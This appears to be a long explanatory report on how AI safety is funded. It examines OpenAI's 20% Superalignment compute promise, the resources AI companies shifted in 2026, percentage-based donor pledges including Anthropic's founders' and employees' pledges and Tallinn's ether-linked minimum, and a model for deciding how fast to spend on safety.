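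There is some support for choosing a share before anyone can justify the number. Gan models customers and capability research as sources of safety compute, and also tests rules that hold safety at a constant share. Committing to such a rule before learning how well safety research works has little downside, provided that the research does not also speed up capabilities. Gan also finds that much of the work is best done early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces every later danger. Early safety work paid for by customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario, and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. Gan acknowledges that these results depend on assumed risks, so a company can't use them to decide what share to choose.

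Gan's starting assumptions allow a comparison between the academics' third and OpenAI's fifth. The model's AI lab uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers, so safety gets 9 per cent of research compute. Raising that to a third would take 18 per cent of all compute. A promise of 20 per cent of all compute would come to 36 per cent of research compute, slightly more than the academics wanted. The order can reverse if a lab uses less for customers. According to Gan, one frontier lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending did not go on serving paying customers. A third of that is at least 24 per cent of the total, more than OpenAI's 20.

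### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work, so compute was a natural thing to promise.

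OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes its compute commitment in two ways. The first paragraph introduces a new team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which suggests that the compute belongs to that team. A later passage dedicates the 20 per cent, over the next four years, to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", a research problem to which OpenAI expects "many teams to contribute".

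Both versions limit the promise to compute "secured to date", and many people missed this. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post described the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

The difference is large for a fast-growing company. To use invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and its fleet doubled every year. A fifth of the original fleet is 20,000 chips. The promise could mean a fifth of whatever the company owns each year, the same 20,000 chips for all four years, or 20,000 chip-years in total, where a chip-year is the use of one chip for a year.

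| Year from July 2023 | Whole fleet | A fifth of the current fleet | 20,000 chips throughout | 20,000 chip-years, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (20%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Second | 200,000 | 40,000 (20%) | 20,000 (10%) | 5,000 (2.5%) |
| Third | 400,000 | 80,000 (20%) | 20,000 (5%) | 5,000 (1.3%) |
| Fourth | 800,000 | 160,000 (20%) | 20,000 (2.5%) | 5,000 (0.6%) |
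| All four, in chip-years | 1,500,000 | 300,000 (20%) | 80,000 (5.3%) | 20,000 (1.3%) |

The most generous reading gives safety 15 times as much as the least generous one. Only the last two columns fit the words "secured to date", unless "secured" includes chips OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would increase the starting figure. New chips are faster than old ones, so the true shares in the last two columns would fall faster than the table shows.

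One source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent a year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, the team would have waited three years for a final instalment of 14,000 to 17,000 chips, which by then would have been only about 2 per cent of the illustrative fleet.

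About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI divided its chips among teams every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between allocations. Management routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team published one substantial paper, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

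Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work at the company, and the team lost the person best able to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike made much the same complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

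A New Yorker profile of Altman from April 2026 reportedly put the team's actual compute at 1 to 2 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* does not repeat the figure, but says the profile draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. If the figure is right, the team got less than the 5 per cent that an even spread would have given it in the first year.

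OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. In the summer of 2024 it told a group of US senators that the 20 per cent was for AI safety "over a multi-year period" and had always covered work across the company, not just one team. In the announcement, OpenAI did say it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports the second claim. But it also described the new effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20 per cent, it is using a wider definition than the one it published.

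The four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that OpenAI has broken its promise. The company could still easily meet the literal promise at the last moment, since a fifth of its 2023 compute must be a small part of what it has today. But Kahn's sources say that OpenAI refused chips to the team it had created for the purpose and did not tell the team when they would come. By Gan's argument for early spending, the delay is a loss even if OpenAI makes up the full amount by the deadline.

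### What companies moved in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 that they had shifted resources to safety. In August OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and used the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of them. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

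Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to safety. This is a smaller share than the 20 per cent promised in 2023, but of a larger total. In the illustrative fleet of 800,000 chips, it amounts to 40,000 to 80,000 chips, or two to four times the 20,000 promised in 2023.

It is unclear how much of this is research. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute it needs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If it monitored everything it ran, the monitors would use 20 of every 120 chips, or a sixth of its compute. Monitoring about a quarter of its work would use 5 per cent, and monitoring a little over half would use 10 per cent. Monitoring can make a company safer right away, because it may catch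 a model that is misbehaving. But if it makes up most of the 5 to 10 per cent, OpenAI may have moved very little compute to research on aligning a superintelligent system.

Anthropic's announcement, which concerned staff and time, came in an essay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The first group came mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training (the long first stage of training a model) and inference (running finished models). In Gan's terms, they came from both capability research and customer services. Calculating the share of technical employees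 moved requires knowing how many Anthropic has.

Anthropic also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. A company that delays like this loses money and competitive position, but no measure of safety budgets, compute or staff would include the loss. The delay is closer to the slowdown that Jones suggests as an alternative to research spending.

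Six weeks is a modest delay at Anthropic's current speed. The research nonprofit METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, a year that included a complete six-week halt would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. But Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public 11 days earlier, closed up 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but one day's trading is weak evidence that safety costs a company little.

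Anthropic paired the delay with a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Like the delay, the rule slows capability work without increasing a safety budget.

### Budget, compute and headcount as measures

A budget share is the broadest of the three measures, since it can cover salaries, chips and grants to outside researchers. But outsiders seldom see the accounts it depends on, and a company can raise its share without doing any more safety work. The company could start counting cybersecurity, content moderation and legal compliance as safety, or it could move other costs out of the research budget. For example, a company that spends $3 billion of a $15 billion AI research budget on safety has a share of 20 per cent. If it reclassifies $6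 billion of training costs as product development, the research budget falls to $9 billion and the share rises to one third, the academics' figure.

Compute is easier to count, and AI companies are short of it, so giving it up is a real sacrifice. But companies can switch chips between uses. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, because the same experiment can serve either purpose. A company could therefore reach its target by relabelling experiments it would have run anyway, or by running large, uninformative ones. Compute is also a poor measure of work that needs few chips, such as theory or the design of safety rules.

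Headcount is easier to estimate from outside than budgets or compute. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. Anthropic's transfers of dozens of employees and then more than 100 would add substantially to that total. But the total would then include people who protect the company's models from theft. Their work is valuable if a stolen model could help a terrorist, but it is different from studying whether a model has dangerous aims.

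Staff are the easiest resource to relabel. A company can change a job title, or count engineers who spend one day a week on safety as full members of the safety team. Even an accurate headcount doesn't show whether people have the resources they need. On paper, Superalignment had some of the best researchers in the field, but management refused them chips. In the illustration above, 20,000 chips would have given each of the 25 remaining members 800.

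Each measure has a different weakness, so a company's commitment to safety is harder to misread if it reports all three. If a company claims to devote 20 per cent of its compute to safety but only 2 per cent of its research staff, outsiders can ask how it uses the compute. The gap may be justified if the company is automating alignment research, as OpenAI planned to do in 2023, but the company may also be counting the monitoring of its ordinary products as safety work.

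### Safety work that also improves products

Critics of spending targets can point out that a lot of safety work is good for business. AIwire reports that OpenAI's earlier alignment research included training models with human feedback, a technique that also makes a chatbot more helpful and easier to sell. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't invent facts. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which protects its trade secrets as well as the public.

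If a company would have paid for this work anyway, counting it towards a target changes only the reported percentage. More seriously, safety research may speed up the development of dangerous systems. An AI able to do alignment research as well as a person could probably do capability research too, so the Superalignment plan would have produced both if it had worked. Gan finds that such spillovers undermine the case for committing to a fixed share in advance, because they change the rule's cost.

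Commercial value can also help safety work last, because a company has a reason to keep paying for profitable work when public attention moves on or money gets tight. Superalignment had no product to sell and lasted ten months. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote of the need for "harmony of safety and capabilities" and put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Such testing is safety work by most definitions, and a company would be reckless to ignore it, but OpenAI also needs to do it before it can release a product.

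A spending target has the most effect if it covers only work that a company would not fund for commercial reasons. Nobody can directly observe which work that is, but OpenAI's 2023 announcement used a workable approximation by separating the alignment of future superintelligent systems from the safety of current products. The boundary is blurred, since methods for reading a model's internal workings might help with both, but it would still have kept most routine product testing out of the 20 per cent.

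The academics' proposed third has no such boundary, since its list mixes bias and reliability with loss of control. A company that counted all its product testing, security and moderation might therefore reach a third without changing much. Spending a third of the research budget on work with no commercial return would require far more, and OpenAI's team of about 25 people in 2024 suggests that the company was far from doing so.

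## Setting a personal pledge: donors, founders and employees

Individual donors used percentage rules long before AI companies did. Members of Giving What We Can promise a tenth of their income, and billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise more than half of their wealth. The seven co-founders of Anthropic have promised 80 per cent. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who finances SFF, tied his minimum yearly giving to the price of a cryptocurrency.

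### The terms of each pledge

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009. Members pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income, usually until retirement, to whichever organisations can best use it to improve other people's lives. A researcher who earns $150,000 a year would give at least $15,000 of it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, as having publicly signed the pledge.

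Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give more than half of their wealth to charity, while they are alive or in their wills. The organisers call this a moral commitment, not a legal contract.

Anthropic's co-founders made a joint pledge to give to charity in general. Tallinn pledged that each year from 2020 to 2024 he would make grants worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

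| Pledge | What the amount depends on | Deadline | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 10% of yearly income | Every year, usually until retirement | Members record their own gifts | Nothing, and members can resign |
| Giving Pledge | More than half of wealth, with no valuation date | Death | Nobody | Criticism at most |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of wealth, or of Anthropic shares | None | Nobody | No legal penalty |
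| Tallinn, 2020–2024 | 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price | The end of each year | Anyone, from his published totals and the market price | Loss of reputation |

None of these pledges carries a penalty, so the practical difference is how easily someone could notice a breach. If Tallinn had fallen short in 2022, anyone with his grant list and a price chart could have pointed it out the following January. An Anthropic founder could give nothing by 2040 without missing a deadline.

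### Income, wealth and shares

Whether a pledge is a share of income or of wealth matters more than the percentage. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, each co-founder holds shares worth about $20 billion. If one of them draws a salary of $1 million and sells no shares, a tenth of income is $100,000 a year, or about 0.0005% of the value of the shares. A tenth of income becomes large only when the founder sells, because the gain then counts as income. For a salaried researcher with few savings, a tenth of income is a real sacrifice, while half of wealth might be less than one month's pay.

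Another difficulty with pledging a share of wealth is that wealth changes. A signer of the Giving Pledge who has $10 billion, earns 7 per cent a year on it and gives away 3 per cent a year will have given $8.9 billion after 20 years and still have $21.9 billion. The gifts equal 89 per cent of the fortune at signing, but only 29 per cent of the gifts and remaining wealth combined. Whether the signer is on course depends on the date of the valuation, which the pledge doesn't set, and the signer can still make up the difference in their will.

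Accounts of the Anthropic pledge disagree about what the 80 per cent is a percentage of. Fortune (2026) described it in June as 80 per cent of the founders' wealth, and so did The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* in October. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, gives it as 80 per cent of their personal equity, meaning their shares in the company. As long as nearly all their wealth is in Anthropic, the two amounts are almost the same. They would differ if a founder sold half of a $20 billion holding and kept the cash. Eighty per cent of wealth would still be $16 billion, but 80 per cent of the remaining shares would be $8 billion. Nothing suggests that any founder plans this. Pledging a stated number of shares, held on a stated date, would prevent a later sale from reducing the commitment.

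### Tallinn's minimum

Tallinn's unusual formula solves a problem for anyone whose fortune is in a single volatile asset. A fixed promise of $40 million a year could ruin a donor after a crash or become trivial after a boom. Tallinn's minimum pledge instead rose and fell with the price of ether. Because he used the year's lowest price, he could sell 20,000 ether on any day of the year and be sure of covering the pledge, before tax and fees.

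Each year he reports how much he gave alongside the floor. In 2023 ether's lowest price was about $1,190, which made the floor $23.8 million, and he reported $44 million in grants. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which made the floor $42 million, and he reported $51 million. He counted only what he calls endpoint grants, which go to the people doing the work. Money he gave to an intermediary did not count until the intermediary passed it on, so his totals avoid the double counting that inflates estimates for the field.

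The arrangement protects the donor better than the recipients. If ether is at $3,000 in January, recipients know only that the year's floor cannot exceed $60 million. If the price then fell to $1,000 for a single day in November, the floor would drop to $20 million, after they had hired staff based on the higher figure. In practice, Tallinn gave well above the floor in both years, so recipients would have been right to treat it as a worst case.

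### What the flotation showed about the founders' pledge

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings allow a rough check on the founders' promise. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they hold about 240 million shares each. At $83 a share, the seven holdings are worth $139 billion, and the promised 80 per cent is $112 billion, the figure that the Associated Press published.

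The same promise had been worth much less a few weeks before. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) used the last private share price to value the founders' combined stock at about $99 billion in October. Early in the year, when investors valued the whole company at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge roughly tripled in value within the year without the founders promising anything more, and a fall in the share price would shrink it.

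Anthropic plays down the legal weight of the pledges. Canelakes reports that the company calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus, the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. American courts sometimes enforce a written pledge to a particular charity, especially if the charity has spent money in reliance on it, but a promise to give to charity in general gives no particular charity a claim.

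Still, "revocable" is a legal term, and a company selling shares has good reason to use it. Investors need to know that nobody can force the founders to sell, and the founders would not want strangers suing them over the details. The wording shows that the promise has no legal force, but it isn't evidence that the founders intend to break it.

Outsiders will be able to do some checking anyway. US securities rules require a listed company's directors and senior officers to report gifts of its shares within two business days, so gifts by the founders who hold such positions should become visible. If a founder moves shares into a donor-advised fund, the filings will show the transfer but not what the fund later pays out.

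Founders often delay giving away shares because the shares carry votes, but this reason is weaker at Anthropic than at most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special Class F share, held by a company that the co-founders control, with 50.1 per cent of the votes in general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The founders should therefore be able to give away ordinary shares and keep that voting power, although a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

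### How the employee match works

Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge, which gives them a stronger incentive to give than the founders' example does. It adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every share pledged by newer staff.

Take an employee who pledges $1 million of stock at the offer price, or about 12,000 shares.

| | Employee's shares | Company's match | Total for charity |
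|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-serving employee | $1M | $3M | $4M |
| Newer employee | $1M | $1M | $2M |

Before any tax relief, the longer-serving employee gives up 25 cents for each dollar that goes to charity, and the newer one gives up 50 cents. If the employer's match goes to the charity the employee chooses, the longer-serving employee can direct twice as much money for the same sacrifice.

These amounts are in stock, so their value changes with the share price. A pledge and match worth $4 million when trading opened at $111.50 was worth $3.1 million two trading days later, when the shares closed at $87.64. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the company pays the match in non-voting Class N shares. These generally convert to ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider, so a charity should lose little by receiving them.

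About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its pledge-matching programme. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares, an average match of 2.3 to 1. That ratio is consistent with longer-serving staff having pledged about two thirds of the stock. At $95 a share, the match would require about 560 million shares. The average pledge would be close to $9 million per participant, although a few early employees probably account for much of the total and former employees may also have pledged.

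A donation match makes it harder to judge employees' generosity from what they give. An employee offered three dollars for every dollar donated may give only because of the match, while a colleague may have planned to give anyway. In both cases, the company's contribution is new money for charity, since the shares would otherwise have stayed with Anthropic's investors.

### The Public Benefit Fund

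On 18 October Anthropic announced a third source of shares, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company has put 846.8 million shares into it, 5 per cent of the total at the end of June, counting options and similar claims. At the offer price the stake is worth $70 billion. Whereas the founders alone bear the cost of their own pledge, all shareholders bear the cost of the fund, because each now owns a slightly smaller part of the company.

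The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so unlike the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, it is not independent of the donor. Until the fund pays something out, the shares have only moved within Anthropic. Sultan and Shah reported for Reuters that governance details would come in the following months. By late November, Anthropic had given no timetable for distributions.

The board may, but need not, add another 2 per cent of the company whenever its value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at $124.50 a share and would be worth around $45 billion. Anthropic contrasted this design with the large share awards that companies give their executives. "We are instead directing that equity to the public benefit," it said, as quoted in Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*. The comparison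 is fair, since many boards pay their chief executives with awards that grow with the company's value.

Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme together dedicate roughly 20 per cent of its shares to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At the offer price, those shares are worth about $248 billion.

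| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who can still change course |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112B | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70B | Anthropic, over timing and recipients |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $20B | Employees, over the choice of charity |
| Company match | About $46B | Depends on the employees' pledges |

So "dedicated" is too strong a word for 45 per cent of the value, which the founders could still keep.

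### A pledge to charity is not a pledge to AI safety

These pledges do not require donors to fund AI safety, though people in the field often discuss the sums as if they were on their way to it. Giving What We Can's members can fulfil their pledge by funding malaria nets, and many do. The Giving Pledge covers any charitable cause, including universities. Anthropic's founders have not named a cause for their pledges.

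Anthropic has so far mostly funded causes other than AI safety. It pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a toy programme and similar causes. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. Another $150 million pays for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help them use AI. The spending closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. Canelakes classes that as policy spending, not charity. The Public Benefit Fund could not make a similar gift from its shares, because Anthropic has ruled out using them for lobbying or political donations.

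Anthropic suggests using the fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI displaces. The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Charities in fields from global health to animal welfare hope to receive some of the employees' money. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing influenced many technology donors, told the Associated Press that he hoped a great deal of it would go towards reducing extreme poverty.

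There are also reasons to expect a good share of the money to go to safety. The founders set up Anthropic because they thought AI was dangerous, and many of the staff have ties to effective altruism, whose donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. It expects advisers such as Longview and the Astralis Foundation to receive some of the new money. But the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, and registrations for one conference are weak evidence of how 5,300 people will give.

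An illustration shows how much depends on the choice of cause. Assume that the founders keep their promise in full, that a tenth of the $112 billion goes to AI safety and that they spend a tenth of that portion each year. The result is

$$\$112\text{ billion} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx \$1.1\text{ billion a year}$$

That is about 60 per cent of what the 13 main funders expect to give in 2026. Both tenths are round-number assumptions, and no founder has announced either.

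Other assumptions give very different answers. Coefficient Giving put about 40 per cent of its 2025 giving into AI safety by the broadest count. If the founders did the same, and still spent a tenth a year, safety would get $4.5 billion a year. If they gave safety 1 per cent, it would get $112 million a year, less than Coefficient's single grant to Resolution. An organisation planning for growth can therefore infer very little about its own prospects from the $112 billion headline figure. Most of the money also could not arrive before the spring of 2027, because of waiting periods on share sales.

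### Whether pledgers keep their word

The evidence on large pledges is discouraging but hard to interpret. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, reviewed the first 15 years of the Giving Pledge. It judged that eight of the 22 American signers who had died had met their pledge. Among the living original signers, it found one couple, John and Laura Arnold, who had already given away half their wealth. The combined wealth of the 32 original American signers who were still billionaires had grown by 166 per cent after inflation.

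The growth in wealth does not prove bad faith, since living signers have until death to comply and a fortune in technology shares can grow faster than anyone could sensibly give it away. The figure of eight out of 22 is more troubling because the deadline had passed for those signers. But estates take years to settle, and outsiders may not know about private gifts. The institute also found that most of the money the original signers had given went to private foundations. American law counts these gifts as charity immediately, but a foundation may take decades to pass the money on.

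It is hard to work out what share of their wealth donors have given away, even when they publish a lot, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna do. The couple signed in 2010. Transformer's comparisons imply that Coefficient had given away about $4 billion by early 2026 and that Moskovitz had roughly $10 billion left. The Associated Press reported in November that Coefficient had directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that figure includes some of other donors' money. As a share of the money given plus the money left, the couple's giving comes to nearly 30 per cent using the lower figure and around 45 per cent using the higher one. They have also moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. On either figure, they have given away a much larger share than most signers, and they started young.

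That was unusual in their industry. Earlier technology founders tended to turn to charity long after their companies went public, often in retirement. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster, because many of them believe that the technology will soon bring both extreme danger and great promise. A software billionaire in 2005 had no such reason to hurry. Anthropic's founders have yet to make a large payment, though they had few opportunities to sell shares until November.

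Tallinn is the clearest example of a major AI safety donor who kept a pledge. He reported totals above the minimum he had pledged, and anyone could repeat the calculation. But one careful donor's record is weak evidence about pledgers in general, and Tallinn may have chosen a checkable promise because he was already sure he would keep it.

Giving What We Can asks members who take its 10 per cent pledge to log their own donations. When someone stops logging, the organisation cannot easily tell whether they have also stopped giving. The people who keep logging are probably the most committed, so an average of recorded gifts that left out members who stopped logging would overstate how well members as a group keep the pledge.

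A sincere pledger can also lose the money. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, signed the Giving Pledge in 2022, months before the company's collapse exposed his fraud. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pandemics, points out that if Anthropic's value collapsed, its employees' promised gifts would shrink. But unlike many FTX grantees, charities would not have to return what they had already received, because the employees earned their shares legitimately.

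### A fixed percentage or a yearly judgement

The case for a fixed percentage is largely practical. A person who decides every December how much to give can always find a reason to give less this time, such as a new roof or a bad year in the markets. Someone who has promised 10 per cent has already made that decision and can concentrate on choosing recipients. A fixed percentage is also easy to tell other people, and easier for them to copy than an amount based on one donor's circumstances.

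The larger benefit may be that other people copy the pledge. If one person's public pledge leads one colleague on a similar income to do the same, its effect doubles. David Callahan, editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, thinks Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg had a similar influence when they set up their giving around the time of Facebook's flotation, changing what people expected of technology founders. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders made the same pledge, and half of the staff have joined the matching programme, though the match itself must explain much of the staff's participation.

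The main weakness of a percentage pledge is that the same percentage is a smaller sacrifice for a richer person. A person who earns $40,000 and gives a tenth has $36,000 to live on. An Anthropic founder who gives away 80 per cent of shares worth $20 billion still has $4 billion. Singer has long proposed a sliding scale, with higher percentages for higher incomes. Giving What We Can offers members a stricter alternative, the Further Pledge, in which they choose an amount to live on and give away the rest. Someone who earns $150,000 and chooses $80,000 would give up to $70,000, compared with $15,000 under the ordinary pledge. These rules better reflect what people can afford, but they take more explaining and fewer people will copy them.

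A percentage of income also doesn't account for what people have already given up. A researcher who leaves a $500,000 job at an AI company for a safety nonprofit that pays $150,000 gives up $350,000 a year, and a 10 per cent pledge would add $15,000 to that. An employee who stays at the company has a different reason to be cautious about donating, because savings make it easier to resign over a safety dispute. Both arguments could justify a smaller donation from someone in the middle of a career, but neither is persuasive for a founder with billions.

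Opportunities vary too. Kaufman argued in December 2025 that if a large amount of Anthropic money was about to reach the charities he supports, his own donations would do more good before it arrived than after. A flat 10 per cent pledge does not adjust for this. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, made a related point to the Associated Press, that turning a large sum into good grants takes hard work. A donor who must give a set amount every year may fund weak projects when good ones are scarce. But a donor who waits for good opportunities can wait forever, and Soskis's remark about the safe suggests that many do. Donors can avoid much of this conflict by putting the fixed percentage into a donor-advised fund each year, out of personal reach, and making grants from it when they find projects worth funding.

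For people with ordinary salaries, 10 per cent of income is a sensible minimum, and those who can easily afford more should give more. For founders, an income rule is close to useless, and a pledge to give a share of wealth is too loose without a deadline. Tallinn's method would suit them better. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has promised 80 per cent of their wealth, or about 192 million shares. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is 9.6 million shares a year, worth about $800 million at a yearly low of $83. If all seven adopted Tallinn's method and gave a tenth of the money to AI safety, the field could expect around $560 million a year at that price, and anyone with a list of their grants could check whether they had given it.

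## Deciding how fast to spend

A donor with $100 million for AI safety could give it all away next year, or invest it and give $5 million a year for decades. The better choice depends on how much the invested money earns, how much recipients can use in a year, when advanced AI arrives, and whether early research makes later research more productive.

### What a donor gains and loses by waiting

At 8.5 per cent a year, roughly the historical return on large American companies' shares, $1 million becomes $1.5 million in five years. But money meant to make advanced AI safe is of little use if the AI arrives first. If the chance of that happening within the next year is $h$, waiting a year multiplies the expected value of the money by $1.085 \times (1-h)$, which is below 1 whenever $h$ is above 7.8 per cent. A donor who puts the chance at 10 per cent therefore needs some other reason to wait.

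Donors may have reason to spread their spending over time because a field can use only so much money at once. A research group that receives twice its usual budget in January will not have twice as many good researchers by December. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that doubling a year's research budget produces only 23 per cent more research. On that assumption, spending $20 million evenly over two years buys 62 per cent more research than spending it all in one.

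How fast to spend also depends on the kind of work. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, points out that people who work close to the time of a danger can target their work better because they know more about it. Other work is worth more when done early, such as setting a field's direction, training people who will train others, and research where each step depends on the last. A funder could therefore pay for courses and basic theory now, and save some money for testing the systems that turn out to be dangerous.

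### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer put these considerations into a single calculation. They ask how a funder should spend to give the best chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, turns out safe. One imaginary funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it between research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Influence is sway over how others develop AI, gained through policy or personal contacts. Three quantities change over time, money ($M$), research ($R$) and influence ($I$):

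$$\dot M = rM - x_R - x_I$$

$$\dot R = x_R^{\eta_R} R^{\alpha_R} + \lambda_R R$$

$$\dot I = c\,x_I^{\eta_I} I^{\alpha_I} + \lambda_I I$$

A dot denotes the rate of change. Money grows at the rate $r$ and shrinks with spending on research ($x_R$) and influence ($x_I$). The exponents $\eta$, set at 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, make each extra dollar in a given year less productive than the last. If $\alpha$ is positive, past work makes new work easier, and if it is negative, past work makes new work harder. The $\lambda$ terms represent decay. Research loses 3 per cent of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in under three years. Influence also becomes more expensive as competitors try to sway the same companies, which lowers $c$.

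Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, $S$. The chance of success if AGI arrives at time $t$ follows an S-shaped curve, and the funder tries to maximise its average over all possible arrival dates:

$$Q(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}, \qquad U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-d\,t}\,\mathrm{d}t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that AGI arrives at $t$, and $l$ and $S_0$ describe how hard the problem is. The discount $d$ is 2 per cent a year, mainly for the risk that some other catastrophe happens first. Because of the S shape, the first efforts achieve little, later ones achieve a lot, and the last ones add little.

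The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the gains in $U$ over spending 4 per cent a year forever.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
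| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

The date matters most when the problem is hard. A funder with decades to prepare can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but eight years is too short for that. The best spending rate also rises if research builds strongly on earlier research. More surprisingly, it rises if research gets harder as it accumulates, a result that Cook and Corlouer did not fully explain.

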